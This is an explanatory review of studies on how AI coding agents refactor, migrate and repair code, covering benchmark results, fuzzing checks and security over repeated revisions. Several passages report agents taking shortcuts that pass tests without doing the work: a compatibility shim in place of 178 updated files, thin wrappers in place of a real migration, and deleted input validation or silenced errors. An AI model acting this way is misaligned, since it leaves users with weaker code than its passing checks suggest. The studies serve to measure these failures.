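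### What the agents did instead

In the Mockito task, the developers had divided one large package into five and renamed several of its main classes. Given the short prompt "Improve internal organization and naming", both GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 mostly corrected misspelt class names and tidied a few others. GPT-5.2 met none of the rules, and Sonnet met about 1% of them by coincidence. When the judge picked from GPT-5.2's five plans, the model moved code into all five packages and updated more than 60 files, but it still renamed none of the classes.

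Agents also took shortcuts. The developers of the AWS command-line tool had replaced an outside package called `mock` in their tests with the version built into Python, which meant updating 178 test files. GPT-5.2 left all 178 files unchanged. It edited two central files and added a compatibility shim, a small piece of code that makes the old `import mock` lines load the built-in version. The shim removes the need for the outside package, but the tests still contain imports that appear to use it.

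Sometimes an agent worked on the wrong part of the program. For example, the short prompt for Bytebase, a database management tool, was "Refactor routing system". The developers had standardised the names of page addresses in the web interface. Sonnet 4.5 reorganised the server's routing code, and GPT-5.2 removed an old method from the interface. Both scored 0, and planning did not help either. With detailed instructions, both met all the rules.

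### Does a low score mean a bad choice?

The Bytebase result is weak evidence about judgement, because the project has routing code in both the server and the web interface, and nothing in the prompt indicates which one needs work. A skilled developer new to the project could easily have made the same choice as Sonnet. Thillen and colleagues did not test people on the short prompts and acknowledge that they don't know how well a person would do.

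The prompt for the gqlgen task was also short, but it pointed towards one well-known change. GPT-5.2 met every rule on this task without a plan, and Sonnet met 93.3%. So part of the gap between the two conditions comes from missing information, which better judgment couldn't supply.

The scoring also favours large changes. Every task comes from a commit that touched at least 45 files, so an agent that makes a small, sensible improvement will usually score close to 0. Some project owners would prefer the small change because it would be quicker to review.

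An agent can also lose marks for making a correct change slightly differently from the developers. In the AWS task, Sonnet 4.5 updated 144 of the 178 test files but met only 15.6% of the rules. It had imported the built-in package directly, while the developers had imported it through one of the project's own files. The researchers call this penalty "a bit harsh". They had used another model to remove additive rules that were too specific. In a sample of 30 rules, that model kept five of the 15 that a human expert judged too restrictive.

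This last problem probably doesn't explain most of the gap. Over three-quarters of the rules are reductive, so an agent that replaced the old patterns with its own design would still meet most of the rules in a typical task. But GPT-5.2 met only 10.3% of the reductive rules when it worked directly from the short prompt, so in most tasks it left in place the code that the developers had decided to remove.

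The results suggest only that, given a vague request and no plan, these agents tend to make small or local changes and seldom start the kind of reorganisation that the project's developers later made. Finding out whether the agents' choices were worse would require comparing their code directly with the developers' version, for example by having reviewers rate both blind or by timing how long later changes to each take.

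Thillen and colleagues acknowledge that a single human refactoring cannot represent every valid decision. They treat small differences between models as only suggestive because the benchmark has just 100 tasks. They also warn that using language models to build the benchmark may have introduced biases. Sonnet 4.5 wrote the prompts, judged the plans and was also one of the models tested.

People wrote the original code in CodeTaste, so it does not directly show how well a model chooses refactorings for its own programs. A model might find its own code easier to follow, or it might miss problems in a structure it would choose again. Agents' programs got worse in SlopCodeBench, which is consistent with weak judgement about when to refactor, but those agents were not told to refactor.

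The tested models are also old by now. In late November 2026, Thillen and colleagues' public leaderboard still listed only the original five.

### Planting the mess

Researchers can avoid relying on one developer's preferences by starting with good code and making it worse. For *SmellBench*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2026) had an agent add code smells (signs of poor structure, such as duplicated logic) to clean code from seven popular Python projects. They kept a case only if the damaged code still passed its tests. Other agents then tried to remove the smells from the 294 resulting cases, and a language model scored how well they did.

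The agents' instructions always named the code smell and the files involved, so the agents did not have to decide what kind of problem to look for. In one of the two settings, the instructions also named the methods and classes. Even so, the best combination, Sonnet 4.5 running in the agent program Qwen Code, scored only 50.3 out of 100 for removing the smell. The same judge gave the original clean code 96.6, so the judge's strictness explains little of the shortfall.

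Sonnet found the right class or method in 88.8% of cases, and its code passed the tests in 93.9%, but it usually fixed only part of the problem. Lin and colleagues found that agents concentrated on the code smell in one place and missed its effects in other files.

SmellBench also comes closer than CodeTaste to testing a model on its own code. Lin and colleagues give Sonnet 4.5 as an example of the model used to plant the smells, so Sonnet may often have been removing smells it had planted itself. It still did better than the other five models. But it would have planted those smells deliberately, following a description of each, and it may find it harder to recognise the faults it produces while trying to write good code.

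### Carrying out a specified change is still hard

GPT-5.2 scored 69.6% on CodeTaste when told what to do, but its results on *SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cast more doubt on whether agents can reliably carry out a refactoring they are given. The benchmark contains 170 refactorings in seven languages, each with a specification that experts rewrote to remove any ambiguity. The changes are smaller than CodeTaste's, averaging 11.5 files and 262 lines, but the marking is stricter, because an agent gets credit only if it passes every test.

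GPT-5.2 had the best result, completing 41.2% of the tasks with OpenHands, an agent program with a fairly rich set of tools. With a more basic program, it completed only 21.8%. So a single score for GPT-5.2 partly measures the software around the model.

Most failures came from agents stopping too early. About 90% of the developers' changes touched 20 files or fewer, while 90% of the changes by the two models that Shi and colleagues examined touched 10 or fewer. The agents often edited the central files but left other code depending on the old version. Failed attempts still took more steps than successful ones, because agents alternated between making and undoing edits.

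Tests can also miss leftover code. For *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), professional engineers wrote 70 refactoring tasks, each with a checklist. In an example on Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* page, the agent has to move an email service's code for deleting a custom domain into its own function. The checklist includes creating the function, calling it from the original place, and removing four imports that the original file no longer needs. An agent could leave those imports in and still pass every test.

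If only the tests had counted, the models that Raghavendra and colleagues compared would have passed 60–80% of the tasks. With the checklist included, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 48.6%. Agents often copied logic into a new shared module without deleting the old copy, which added to the duplication that the refactoring should have removed.

Newer models do better at this. On Scale Labs' current leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra completes 59.0% of the refactoring tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 completes 56.7%, each with a margin of error of about 6.5 points. The prompts specify what to restructure, so these gains are in carrying out a change and working out its details. We can't infer from them whether newer models would also choose better from a CodeTaste focus area.

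### Replacing a whole technology

The hardest of these tests are migrations, in which an agent moves a project to a different language, framework, platform or build system without changing what the project does. *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) has 20 migrations, such as rewriting a C library in Rust and moving a web application from Vue to React. Agents had 6 to 30 hours for each task.

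A submission had to get through three stages. A language model first checked whether the new technology had really replaced the old one. The submission then had to pass every one of a fixed set of checks, recorded by running the original program. There are 130,118 checks across the 20 tasks. Finally, six other agents each had an hour to find an input on which the old and new programs behaved differently. A submission that failed either of the first two stages scored 0. Otherwise, if s of the six agents found no difference,

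score = 0.4 + 0.6 × s/6.

A migration that held up against three of the six would therefore score 0.7. Hong and colleagues ran eight models at various reasoning-effort levels, with 520 runs in total.

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Not migrated, and failed at least one fixed check | 150 |
| Not migrated, but passed every fixed check | 30 |
| Migrated, but failed at least one fixed check | 252 |
| Migrated and passed every fixed check, but an agent found a difference | 60 |
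| Passed all three stages | 28 |

Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average score of 47.0 out of 100 at its second-highest effort setting. Thirteen of the 20 tasks were not fully solved by any model.

Many of the failed runs passed nearly every check. Of the 340 runs that completed the migration, 58% passed at least 99% of the fixed checks, but only 26% passed them all. Four models moved the same web application to React, and each passed 21,768 of its 21,769 checks. The home page's address ends in `/#/` in the original but in `/` in all four new versions. According to Hong and colleagues, that would break users' bookmarks and shared links.

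As in SlopCodeBench, all-or-nothing scoring doesn't record partial success, and a developer who saw the failed check could probably correct the error quickly. But the agents never saw the fixed checks and had to find any differences by comparing their version with the original.

The fixed checks missed some obscure differences between the original and rewritten code. In one task, agents rewrote a Go library for reading YAML, a format for configuration files, in the Zig language. The original accepts a comma as the decimal point in a time, so it reads `2001-12-14T21:59:43,10Z` as a date and time. One rewritten version treated this value as ordinary text.

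Tests alone are not enough for this kind of work, as the 30 runs that passed every check without a real migration show. In some, the agent kept the old code and wrapped it in a thin layer of the new language. But it is too broad to say, as Hong and colleagues do, that these runs skipped the migration, because in five of them the agent rewrote cmark, a C program that processes formatted text, in Rust. The Rust code followed the C line by line and managed memory by hand in the same way, so it gained little of the memory safety that is a main reason for moving to Rust.

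The cmark agents were told which language to use, but they still had to decide how to redesign the program for it. Even a detailed instruction can leave an agent with design choices to make.

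## Does rewritten code still do the same thing?

A small simplification can change what a program does without anyone noticing. The Python function below returns a value if there is one and a default otherwise.

```python
def choose(x, default):
    if x is None:
        return default
    return x
```

A model might simplify the body to `return x or default`. In Python, `or` returns its second value whenever the first counts as false, which includes 0 and the empty string as well as `None`.

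| `x` | `default` | Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| `None` | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 25 | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| `""` | `"unknown"` | `""` | `"unknown"` |

If a shop uses the function to set discounts, a customer whose discount should be 0% now gets 10%. Tests that cover only the first two rows run every line of the original function, and both versions pass them. `return default if x is None else x` is also one line and gives the right answer in all four cases.

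### Running both versions on the same inputs

*A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) uses differential fuzzing to search for differences like these automatically. Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs. Differential fuzzing runs the original and the rewrite on the same inputs, and any difference in output shows that the behaviour has changed. The original program's outputs serve as the right answers, so nobody has to write them down in advance.

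If C is the original, C′ the rewrite and I the set of generated inputs, the rewrite counts as equivalent only if

C(i) = C′(i) for every i in I.

The inputs have to make sense for the program. For example, a binary search works only on a sorted list, so a difference on an unsorted list would mean little. For this study, GPT-4 had inferred each program's input requirements, and people had checked them. *DIFUZZI* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) describes a later tool that automates this step. Its generator for a binary search builds sorted lists and chooses a target that is only sometimes in the list.

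Dristi and Dwyer tested GPT-4o and five models with downloadable weights: CodeLlama, Codestral, StarChat2, Qwen-2.5-Coder and Olmo-3. They gave each model reference solutions to Python problems from the HumanEval and MBPP collections, which contain single functions, and from APPS, which contains whole programs. They used one prompt to make the code faster and another to simplify it. Both prompts included an instruction to return the code unchanged if the model could not safely improve it.

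The researchers excluded rewrites that failed to compile or took too long, leaving 3,538. They ran each rewritten function on 2,000 inputs and each whole program on 1,000.

| Collection | Existing tests per problem | Rewrites compared | Not equivalent | Non-equivalent rewrites that passed every existing test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.7 | 1,507 | 333 (22.1%) | 69 (20.7%) |
| MBPP | 3.0 | 766 | 194 (25.3%) | 42 (21.6%) |
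| APPS | 21.2 | 1,265 | 406 (32.1%) | 91 (22.4%) |

GPT-4o changed the code's behaviour least often, in 18.6% of its rewrites, and Codestral most often, in 35.1%. Across all six models, asking for simpler code was about as risky as asking for faster code. But GPT-4o's failure rate on HumanEval was 8.5% when simplifying code and 19.7% when making it faster.

In total, 933 rewrites changed the program's behaviour, and 202 of those passed every existing test. Using only those tests, the researchers would have found a failure rate of 20.7% instead of 26.4%. APPS has by far the most tests per problem, but its tests missed a slightly larger share of the changes. Dristi and Dwyer suggest that many of the APPS tests exercise the same parts of a program. If tests for larger projects have similar gaps, some of the CodeTaste refactorings that passed their tests also changed behaviour.

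The paper reports 1,265 rewrites, although 100 APPS problems, six models and two prompts would give at most 1,200. The models are old, and none was rewriting its own code. Widely used rule-based refactoring tools can also introduce subtle changes in behaviour, according to *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models* (2026).

### What fuzzing can miss

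Agreement on 2,000 inputs does not prove that two programs are equivalent. Suppose a rewrite gives a different result for a share p of all valid inputs. If the generator picks N inputs independently and at random, the chance of missing the difference is

(1 − p)ᴺ.

If a rewrite changes the code's behaviour on 1% of inputs, eight random tests would miss the change 92% of the time, while 2,000 would almost certainly catch it. If it changes the behaviour on one input in 1,000, even 2,000 tests would miss it about 14% of the time. These figures are only a rough guide, because people usually choose tests more cleverly than at random, and fuzzers steer towards inputs that reach new parts of the code.

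How the generator picks numbers matters. If it picked whole numbers evenly between minus one million and one million, 2,000 attempts would have only about a 0.1% chance of including 0, the number that exposes the `or` mistake.

Dristi and Dwyer measured how often their later tool, DIFUZZI, misses real differences. They used 500 pairs of Python and Java programs and took the benchmarks' own extensive tests as the reference. Half of the pairs contained two separately written solutions to the same problem. DIFUZZI detected 92% of the pairs in this half that behaved differently, while three language models that judged the code without running it detected 82%, 75% and 51%.

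Qwen 2.5 Coder, the weakest of those models, was right about only 11% of the inputs it predicted would reveal a difference. The tool runs both programs on each input before reporting a difference, so every difference it reports is real.

### A score of 99.99%

Tapader, Rahman and colleagues report much better results in *Code Refactoring with LLM* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, on ten examples of refactored code in five languages, then gave it between zero and ten examples in each prompt. Across 30 combinations of language and number of examples, the correctness score ranged from 78.66% for Python with no examples to 99.99% for Java with ten.

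The score is not simply the share of rewrites that were correct. The model produced five versions of a program each time. If n is the number of versions and e the number with errors, the researchers calculate

Correct@k = 100% if k ≤ n − e, and (n − e)/k otherwise,

and then average the results for k = 1 to 5. Say four of the five versions are correct. Correct@k is 100% for the first four values of k and 80% for the last, so the average is 96%.

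| Correct versions out of five | Share correct | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 80% | 96% |
| 3 | 60% | 87% |
| 2 | 40% | 71.3% |
| 1 | 20% | 45.7% |

This formula makes imperfect results look better, but it cannot explain 99.99%, which requires almost no recorded errors. That figure is also hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that only 98.67% of the Java rewrites compiled in the same setting, since a program that does not compile cannot be correct. The paper also gives 99.99% as the compile rate of the original programs, all of which compiled, so the figure probably stands for 100%.

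The test was small. The original Java code is always 21 lines and 487 characters long, and the original code in the other languages doesn't vary in length either. This suggests that the researchers refactored one short program per language many times. They checked the results with online compilers, code editors and human review. These checks would catch a program that plainly fails, but could easily miss a mistake like `x or default`.

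### Several checks on the same rewrites

The two studies used different models, languages and programs, so we can't tell how much of the difference in their results comes from how they checked the code. *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple* (Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson, 2026) applied several checks to the same set of rewrites. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, refactored 150 files from 15 open-source Java projects, producing 1,455 complete rewrites.

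| Check | Rewrites with a problem |
|---|---|
| Did the rewrite change something other files might depend on, or many of its own dependencies? | 93.8% |
| Did it change conditions, error handling or important calls? | 19.9% |
| Does another file call something that no longer seems to exist? | 7.3% |
| Did it fail the project's relevant tests? | 5 of 65 (7.7%) |

Adding or removing five dependencies is enough to make a rewrite fail the first check, even if the program still works. Of the 60 rewrites that passed their tests, 50 had failed this check. Raising the threshold to 20 dependencies made only a modest difference where the researchers could apply it, because a rewrite can also fail by changing public methods.

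The third check detects problems that are closer to an actual failure, such as a rewrite that renames a public method and updates every use in its own file while other files still call the old name. One rewrite of a mathematics file in Guava, Google's Java library, appeared to break 42 such callers. But the tool found these problems by searching the text of the code, and Waseem and colleagues did not confirm them by compiling each rewrite inside its project.

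Only the tests involved running the code, and only 65 rewrites had a clear test result, so the 7.7% failure rate may be far from the rate for the full set. The researchers found no significant difference in the main risks between models that worked from a single prompt and models that worked in stages with separate planning and checking.

Checks that inspect code without running it can also be too lenient. In *REFINE* (2026), 81.8% to 90.0% of rewrites, depending on the model, passed checks on features such as public method signatures and error handling. Changing `<` to `<=` would leave all those features in place but could produce wrong answers.

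Even with a fixed set of tests, the result depends on how researchers count repeated attempts. In *From Human to Machine Refactoring* (2026), GPT-4 refactored each class in a collection of Python classes ten times. At least one rewrite passed every test for 89% of the classes, and all ten did for 80%. A single attempt succeeded about 86% of the time, which is the relevant figure for a programmer who accepts the first rewrite. The 89% figure is useful if somebody can recognise a correct version among the ten.

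### Asking for better readability again and again

Further rewrites might correct a mistake made in the first one or add new mistakes. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) had GPT-5.1 rewrite code up to five times, each time asking it to make the code easier to read. Each round started from the previous round's result, in a new conversation with no record of earlier changes.

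The researchers took 230 Java files, each 50 to 200 lines long, from a public collection of teaching examples that were meant to be well written. They made two worse versions of each file, one with meaningless names and comments and one with no comments. They then ran all three versions with three prompts. One asked only for better readability, and the others put extra emphasis on names or comments. This produced 10,350 rewritten files.

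The table shows the share of lines that stayed the same in each round with the general prompt.

| Round | Original files | Meaningless names and comments | No comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 31% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 65% | 71% |
| 3 | 86% | 80% | 82% |
| 4 | 89% | 87% | 87% |
| 5 | 92% | 90% | 89% |

GPT-5.1 made most of its changes in the first two rounds and changed much less after that. In the first round, it altered more than half the lines in the original files, even though they needed little work. Heavy changes make more sense for the files with meaningless names. Over five rounds, the average number of methods per file rose from 3.1 to about 6. The files grew from fewer than 60 lines of code to about 73, and most comments inside the code disappeared.

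Some of these changes may have helped, since shorter methods can be easier to understand and removing a comment that repeats the code loses little. But a comment can record why a programmer handled a case in an unusual way, and the next person to edit the file can't recover that reason from the code alone.

With the prompt about names, the model never settled on a stable set. In an average round it renamed something on about 20% of the lines, even when it started from the original files, compared with 5% under the general prompt. For files without comments, the average was 30.5%. Some names alternated between rounds, as if a variable went from `total` to `sum` and back again. Peitek and colleagues suggest that the model has no clear preference among several names and, with no record of its earlier choices, keeps switching between them. The structure of the code was much more stable under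 the same prompt, with few new methods.

The researchers also ran the existing tests for 154 of the files. They used a program to undo the name changes where possible, and reviewed failures by hand so that harmless differences, such as a reworded error message, did not count. Of 59,489 test runs, 1,070 (1.8%) failed. The pass rate fell by less than one percentage point per round. Most failures involved unusual cases such as empty input, and a later round occasionally fixed a failure.

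This looks much better than the 26.4% failure rate in Dristi and Dwyer's study, but Peitek and colleagues counted individual tests, while Dristi and Dwyer counted whole rewrites. A file that fails one of its 20 tests has a 5% failure rate by the first method but counts as a complete failure by the second. GPT-5.1 is also a newer model, and existing tests would miss some changes that fuzzing might find.

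### Why settling is not the same as improving

The falling number of changes shows that GPT-5.1 mostly leaves its own style alone once it has applied it. Peitek and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model has an internal idea of readable code, which is plausible. But a program that deletes every comment would also stop making changes after one round, and the study did not measure whether the final versions were easier to read.

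The model's style also allowed different results for the same code. The original files and the versions without comments started with identical code and a similarity score of 0.98 out of 1. After five rounds, their score had fallen to about 0.87. All three pairs of versions ended near that score, which the researchers treat as evidence that the versions were converging. But this pair had become less alike, so the model did not bring every file to a single best form.

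Models can keep returning to the same program structures even when nobody asks them to improve the code or selects for better programs. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had models repeatedly change small programs that control a character on a grid. Each run lasted 300 steps and kept every valid change, whether or not it improved the program. In 87% of the runs, more than 93% of the changes led back to a program structure that the model had already produced. Some runs alternated between two programs. A conventional method that replaced random parts of the program did not show comparable repetition.

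A model's revisions can improve a text and still settle on a final version. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, asked GPT-5.5 to revise 50 summaries of research papers ten times each. At the lowest randomness setting, every summary reached a version that the model left unchanged, after 2.6 rounds on average. Gemini 3.5 Flash compared versions of ten summaries, chose the final one every time, and judged that the meaning had stayed the same.

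That separate comparison, not the settling, is the evidence for improvement. It is limited because the two models may favor the same style and because it concerns prose. For code, researchers could ask programmers to find a bug or add a feature in each version, without telling them which one the model had refactored, and compare how long they take.

### Security faults over several rounds

Repeated changes can also make a program less secure. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten C and Java programs in which analysis tools and expert reviewers had found no vulnerabilities. GPT-4o then revised each program for ten rounds under four kinds of request: make it faster, add features, improve its security, or make it better. No person corrected the code between rounds.

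The average number of vulnerabilities per program rose from 2.1 in the first round to 6.2 in the last three. Requests for new features led to 158 vulnerabilities, requests for speed to 124, the vague requests to 67, and even requests for better security to 38. In one case, GPT-4o responded to a request for speed by removing a check that kept the program within its allotted memory. Without the check, the code may run faster and give the same answers on ordinary input, but an attacker can supply input that the check would have stopped.

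Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, found a similar problem in Python and Java. They ran GPT-4o through 96 sequences of ten revisions, with the same four kinds of request, and checked the code for known security faults with Semgrep, a static analyser. By the end, 43.7% of the sequences had more faults than at the start. The rate was 52.8% for new features and 28.6% for security improvements. These rates by request type are only approximate, because the four average 41.0% rather than 43.7%.

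Three other models had lower rates on a narrower measure that counted only severe faults. The number of severe faults rose in 10.5% of sequences with GPT-5 Nano, 6.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% with DeepSeek-V3. These rates can't be compared directly with GPT-4o's 43.7%, which includes minor faults.

One precaution is to reject any revision that adds a new warning from the analyser. Chen and colleagues tried this with GPT-5 Nano, and the number of severe faults that Semgrep could detect no longer rose in any sequence. They then had Claude Opus 4.5 look for weakened defences that Semgrep might miss. It found more of these problems at the end than at the start in 20.8% of sequences with the precaution and 12.5% without it. The figure was 22.9% when they accepted only revisions that passed the tests.

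The increase from 12.5% to 20.8% may be due to chance. If each method ran on 96 sequences, as the percentages suggest, the difference is only eight sequences. Chen and colleagues propose that a clean result from the analyser leads the model to attempt larger changes, but in their measurements the total amount of code changed was almost the same with and without the precaution.

One of their examples shows how a fault can get past the analyser. Asked to "simplify the code", the model deleted `validate_user_input`, a function that checked user input before it reached a database. The database commands still followed a safe pattern, so neither Semgrep nor a second analyser, CodeQL, reported a new problem. In another case, the model was asked to improve performance and replaced specific error handling with code that silently ignored every error.

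Chen and colleagues' own system identifies important defences before each revision and rejects changes that remove them. It records the reason for each rejection so that the model can use it when trying again. With this system, the share of sequences with an increase in hidden security problems fell to 2.1%, although that figure depends on Claude's judgement as a reviewer. The system also blocked some changes that users had requested. GPT-5 Nano completed 77.1% of the requested revisions with it, compared with 100% when every change was accepted.

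## Does showing a model its failed program help it fix the bug?

When a program fails a test, a coding agent usually reads the error message and edits the program, which is called self-repair. The alternative is blind resampling, or discarding the program and asking the model the original question again. Models choose their words partly at random, so a new attempt may succeed where the last one failed. If a model solves a problem in 20% of attempts, at least one of five independent attempts will succeed 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% of the time, even though no attempt uses information from the earlier ones.

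Self-repair gives a model extra attempts, so a study that compares it with a single attempt can't show whether any improvement came from the feedback or from the extra attempts. Blind resampling, in which the model tries again without seeing any test output, is a fairer comparison, though it still needs tests to pick out the attempt that worked.

### Repair on a fixed budget

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, made this comparison with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Code Llama. A model first wrote n programs for a problem. For each one that failed, it produced r repairs, each with a short explanation of the fault. The researchers compared the resulting programs, up to n + nr in total, with the same number from blind resampling.

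On 300 problems from the APPS collection, when GPT-4 wrote ten programs and repaired each failure once, its pass rate was 1.05 times what it achieved by writing 20 fresh programs. When it wrote two programs and repaired each failure ten times, its pass rate was only 0.97 times that of 22 fresh programs. A larger set of first attempts is more likely to include one that is nearly right. GPT-3.5 gained almost nothing from repair on these problems.

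Olausson and colleagues suspected that the models' explanations of the bugs were limiting their repairs. When they replaced a weaker model's explanations with a stronger model's, repair beat blind resampling at every budget. They also asked 16 programmers to explain the faults in 40 of GPT-4's failed programs. GPT-4's repairs passed the tests 33.3% of the time with its own explanations and 52.6% of the time with the programmers'. On a quick reading, 32 of 80 explanations from GPT-4 were clearly wrong, compared with 7 of 80 from the programmers.

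### Newer models with up to five attempts

In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) found larger gains with seven newer models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had up to five attempts at a problem. After a failure, it received the problem again with its last program and the error message. The share of problems solved rose by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on HumanEval and by 16.0 to 30.0 points on MBPP. The first two rounds of repair produced at least 76% of each model's gain.

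The models repaired logic errors least often. On HumanEval, they eventually fixed about 77% of programs that used an undefined name and 66% of those with invalid syntax, but only 45% of those that ran and gave a wrong answer. An error message about an undefined name identifies what is missing, but after a failed test the model still has to work out why the answer is wrong.

Some of the gains may not come from fixing bugs. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest gain on HumanEval, but its reasoning text sometimes interfered with the script that extracted code from its replies. This lowered its first score and left more room for improvement.

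All these gains are measured against a single attempt. For four of the models, Arimbur also tested blind resampling on HumanEval, with five attempts per problem.

| Model | Solved with self-repair | Solved with blind resampling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% |

Blind resampling did better than repair for the smallest model, and repair did as well or better for the rest. The differences were small, such as four problems for Llama 3.3 70B. Temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, was also 0 for repair and 0.8 for resampling, so the feedback may not be the only cause of the differences.

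Arimbur reports that repair used 11% to 54% fewer tokens than resampling. But repair stopped as soon as a program passed, while the resampling totals appear to include all five samples for every problem. Llama 3.3 70B used 231,000 tokens for resampling, or about 46,000 for one sample per problem. In the repair runs, it solved 83% of problems on the first try. At that rate, resampling that stopped at the first success would have used fewer than 80,000 tokens, compared with 112,000 for repair.

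### Adding a placebo

In a drug trial, some patients receive a placebo, a treatment without the active ingredient, so that researchers can separate the effect of the drug from the effect of being treated. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, applied the same idea to self-repair. Three sizes of the Qwen2.5-Coder model each made one attempt at 378 short Python tasks from MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests. They then had up to eight retries at every task they had failed, under four conditions:

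1. **Blind resampling:** the model saw only the original task.
2. **Failure notice:** it also saw its failed program and a message that the program was incorrect. This is the placebo.
3. **Test output:** it saw the failed program, an input that caused the failure, the expected result and the actual result.
4. **Test output with reflection:** it saw the same information and had to explain the fault in words before rewriting the program.

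Each condition adds something to the one before, so comparing the two shows the effect of the addition. Comparing blind resampling with the failure notice shows the effect of seeing the failed program. Comparing the failure notice with the test output shows the effect of the diagnostic information. The last comparison shows the effect of reasoning about the fault in words. All retries used the same temperature.

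| Condition | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt only | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| Blind resampling | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Failure notice | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| Test output with reflection | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 214 tasks at the first attempt. Retrying with test output raised the total to 260, a gain of 46 tasks, or 12.2 points. Blind resampling raised it to 283, so the feedback looks like a loss of 23 tasks, or 6.1 points, when compared with resampling instead of a single attempt.

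For the two smaller models, most of the harm came from seeing the failed program. Real test output was no better than the failure notice for the 1.5B model and only 2.6 and 0.8 points better for the others. Neither difference was statistically significant, although a study of this size could miss a small benefit.

Blind resampling also used the fewest tokens at every size. The 1.5B model generated 63,000 tokens with it, 129,000 with test output and 345,000 with reflection. At 7B, reflection had the highest score, but its lead of 0.8 points over blind resampling could easily be chance. Arimbur found more benefit from a similar prompt on larger models. Prompting Llama 3.3 70B to reason step by step about the error increased its gain from repair by 5.5 points, compared with a prompt that only asked for a correction. That comparison is noisy, because the model's first-attempt score varied by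 up to three points between runs.

### Anchoring

Verma attributes the harm to anchoring, a model's tendency to stay close to an earlier attempt it has been shown. To measure it, he scored how similar the text of each attempt was to the one before, with 1 meaning identical. Showing the model its failed program raised the average similarity by 0.30 to 0.38. Between 33% and 68% of those retries scored above 0.95, compared with 2% to 14% under blind resampling.

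Many bugs need only a small fix, so a correct repair can be very similar to the failed program. In the earlier `last_items` function, replacing `len(items) - n` with `max(len(items) - n, 0)` corrects the result for `n = 5`, and the old and new versions would have a character-by-character similarity of about 0.99. Staying close to the failed program is harmful when its whole approach is wrong. The evidence for anchoring is therefore that the models both repeated themselves more and solved fewer tasks. Reflection fits this pattern because it reduced the similarity and did at least as well as the other two conditions that showed the failed program.

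A longer prompt might also distract a small model, whatever the prompt contains. To check this, Verma added two solved examples from other tasks and found no significant effect. But he tested this on first attempts, so the result does not completely rule out distraction during retries.

Anchoring should do less harm as first attempts improve, because a stronger model's failed program is more likely to be nearly right. Verma tested this with further runs, including two sizes of DeepSeek-Coder and an uncompressed copy of the smallest Qwen model. The third column below shows how many points lower each model scored with the failure notice than with blind resampling. The last column divides that loss by the share of tasks the model failed on its first attempt.

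| Model | Solved at first attempt | Points lost | Loss per 100 tasks failed at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 20.1% | 13.8 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, uncompressed | 56.1% | 7.9 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 56.6% | 6.1 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 59.8% | 6.9 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 60.8% | 4.5 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 70.9% | 1.9 | 7 |

The number of points lost has a correlation of 0.96 with the first-attempt score. Part of this is arithmetic, because a model that solves more tasks at first has fewer left to lose. After correcting for that, the loss is much the same for the four weakest configurations and lower for the two strongest. This still fits Verma's explanation, but the evidence is weaker than the correlation suggests.

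### A second placebo study

İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, reached a different conclusion about the content of feedback. The study tested three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. Each model was given only tasks that it had failed in all eight earlier samples, which left 290 task-model pairs. Each model had four new attempts under each condition. A program counted as a success only if it passed a set of hidden tests as well as the tests used for feedback.

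| What the model saw besides the task | Solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (blind resampling) | 26 |
| A request for a corrected, different solution | 23 |
| The request and a failed program | 8 |
| The request, a failed program and generic advice | 11 |
| Up to six failed tests, without the program | 15 |
| The request, a failed program and up to six failed tests | 26 |

İşcan's placebo was generic advice with the same layout and number of bullet points as the failed tests but no information about the task. The models solved 15 more cases with the real tests than with the placebo, a statistically significant difference, so the content of the feedback did help here.

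The two studies also use the word "placebo" differently. Verma's placebo is closest to İşcan's third condition, a failed program with a request to correct it. Adding test results to this kind of prompt raised the number of solved cases from 8 to 26 in İşcan's study but had no clear effect in Verma's. Both studies include a Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B model and tasks from MBPP+, so models and tasks probably don't explain the whole difference in results.

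Several differences between İşcan's and Verma's experiments could explain why their results differ. İşcan's models saw up to six failed tests, while Verma's saw a single failing input. İşcan showed each model the best program it had written so far, including its eight earlier samples, rather than its latest one. A better starting program may make test results easier to use. İşcan also excluded every task that a few ordinary retries would probably have solved. Verma's sample included many such tasks, and a model could often solve them whatever feedback it received. Neither study varied these features one at a time.

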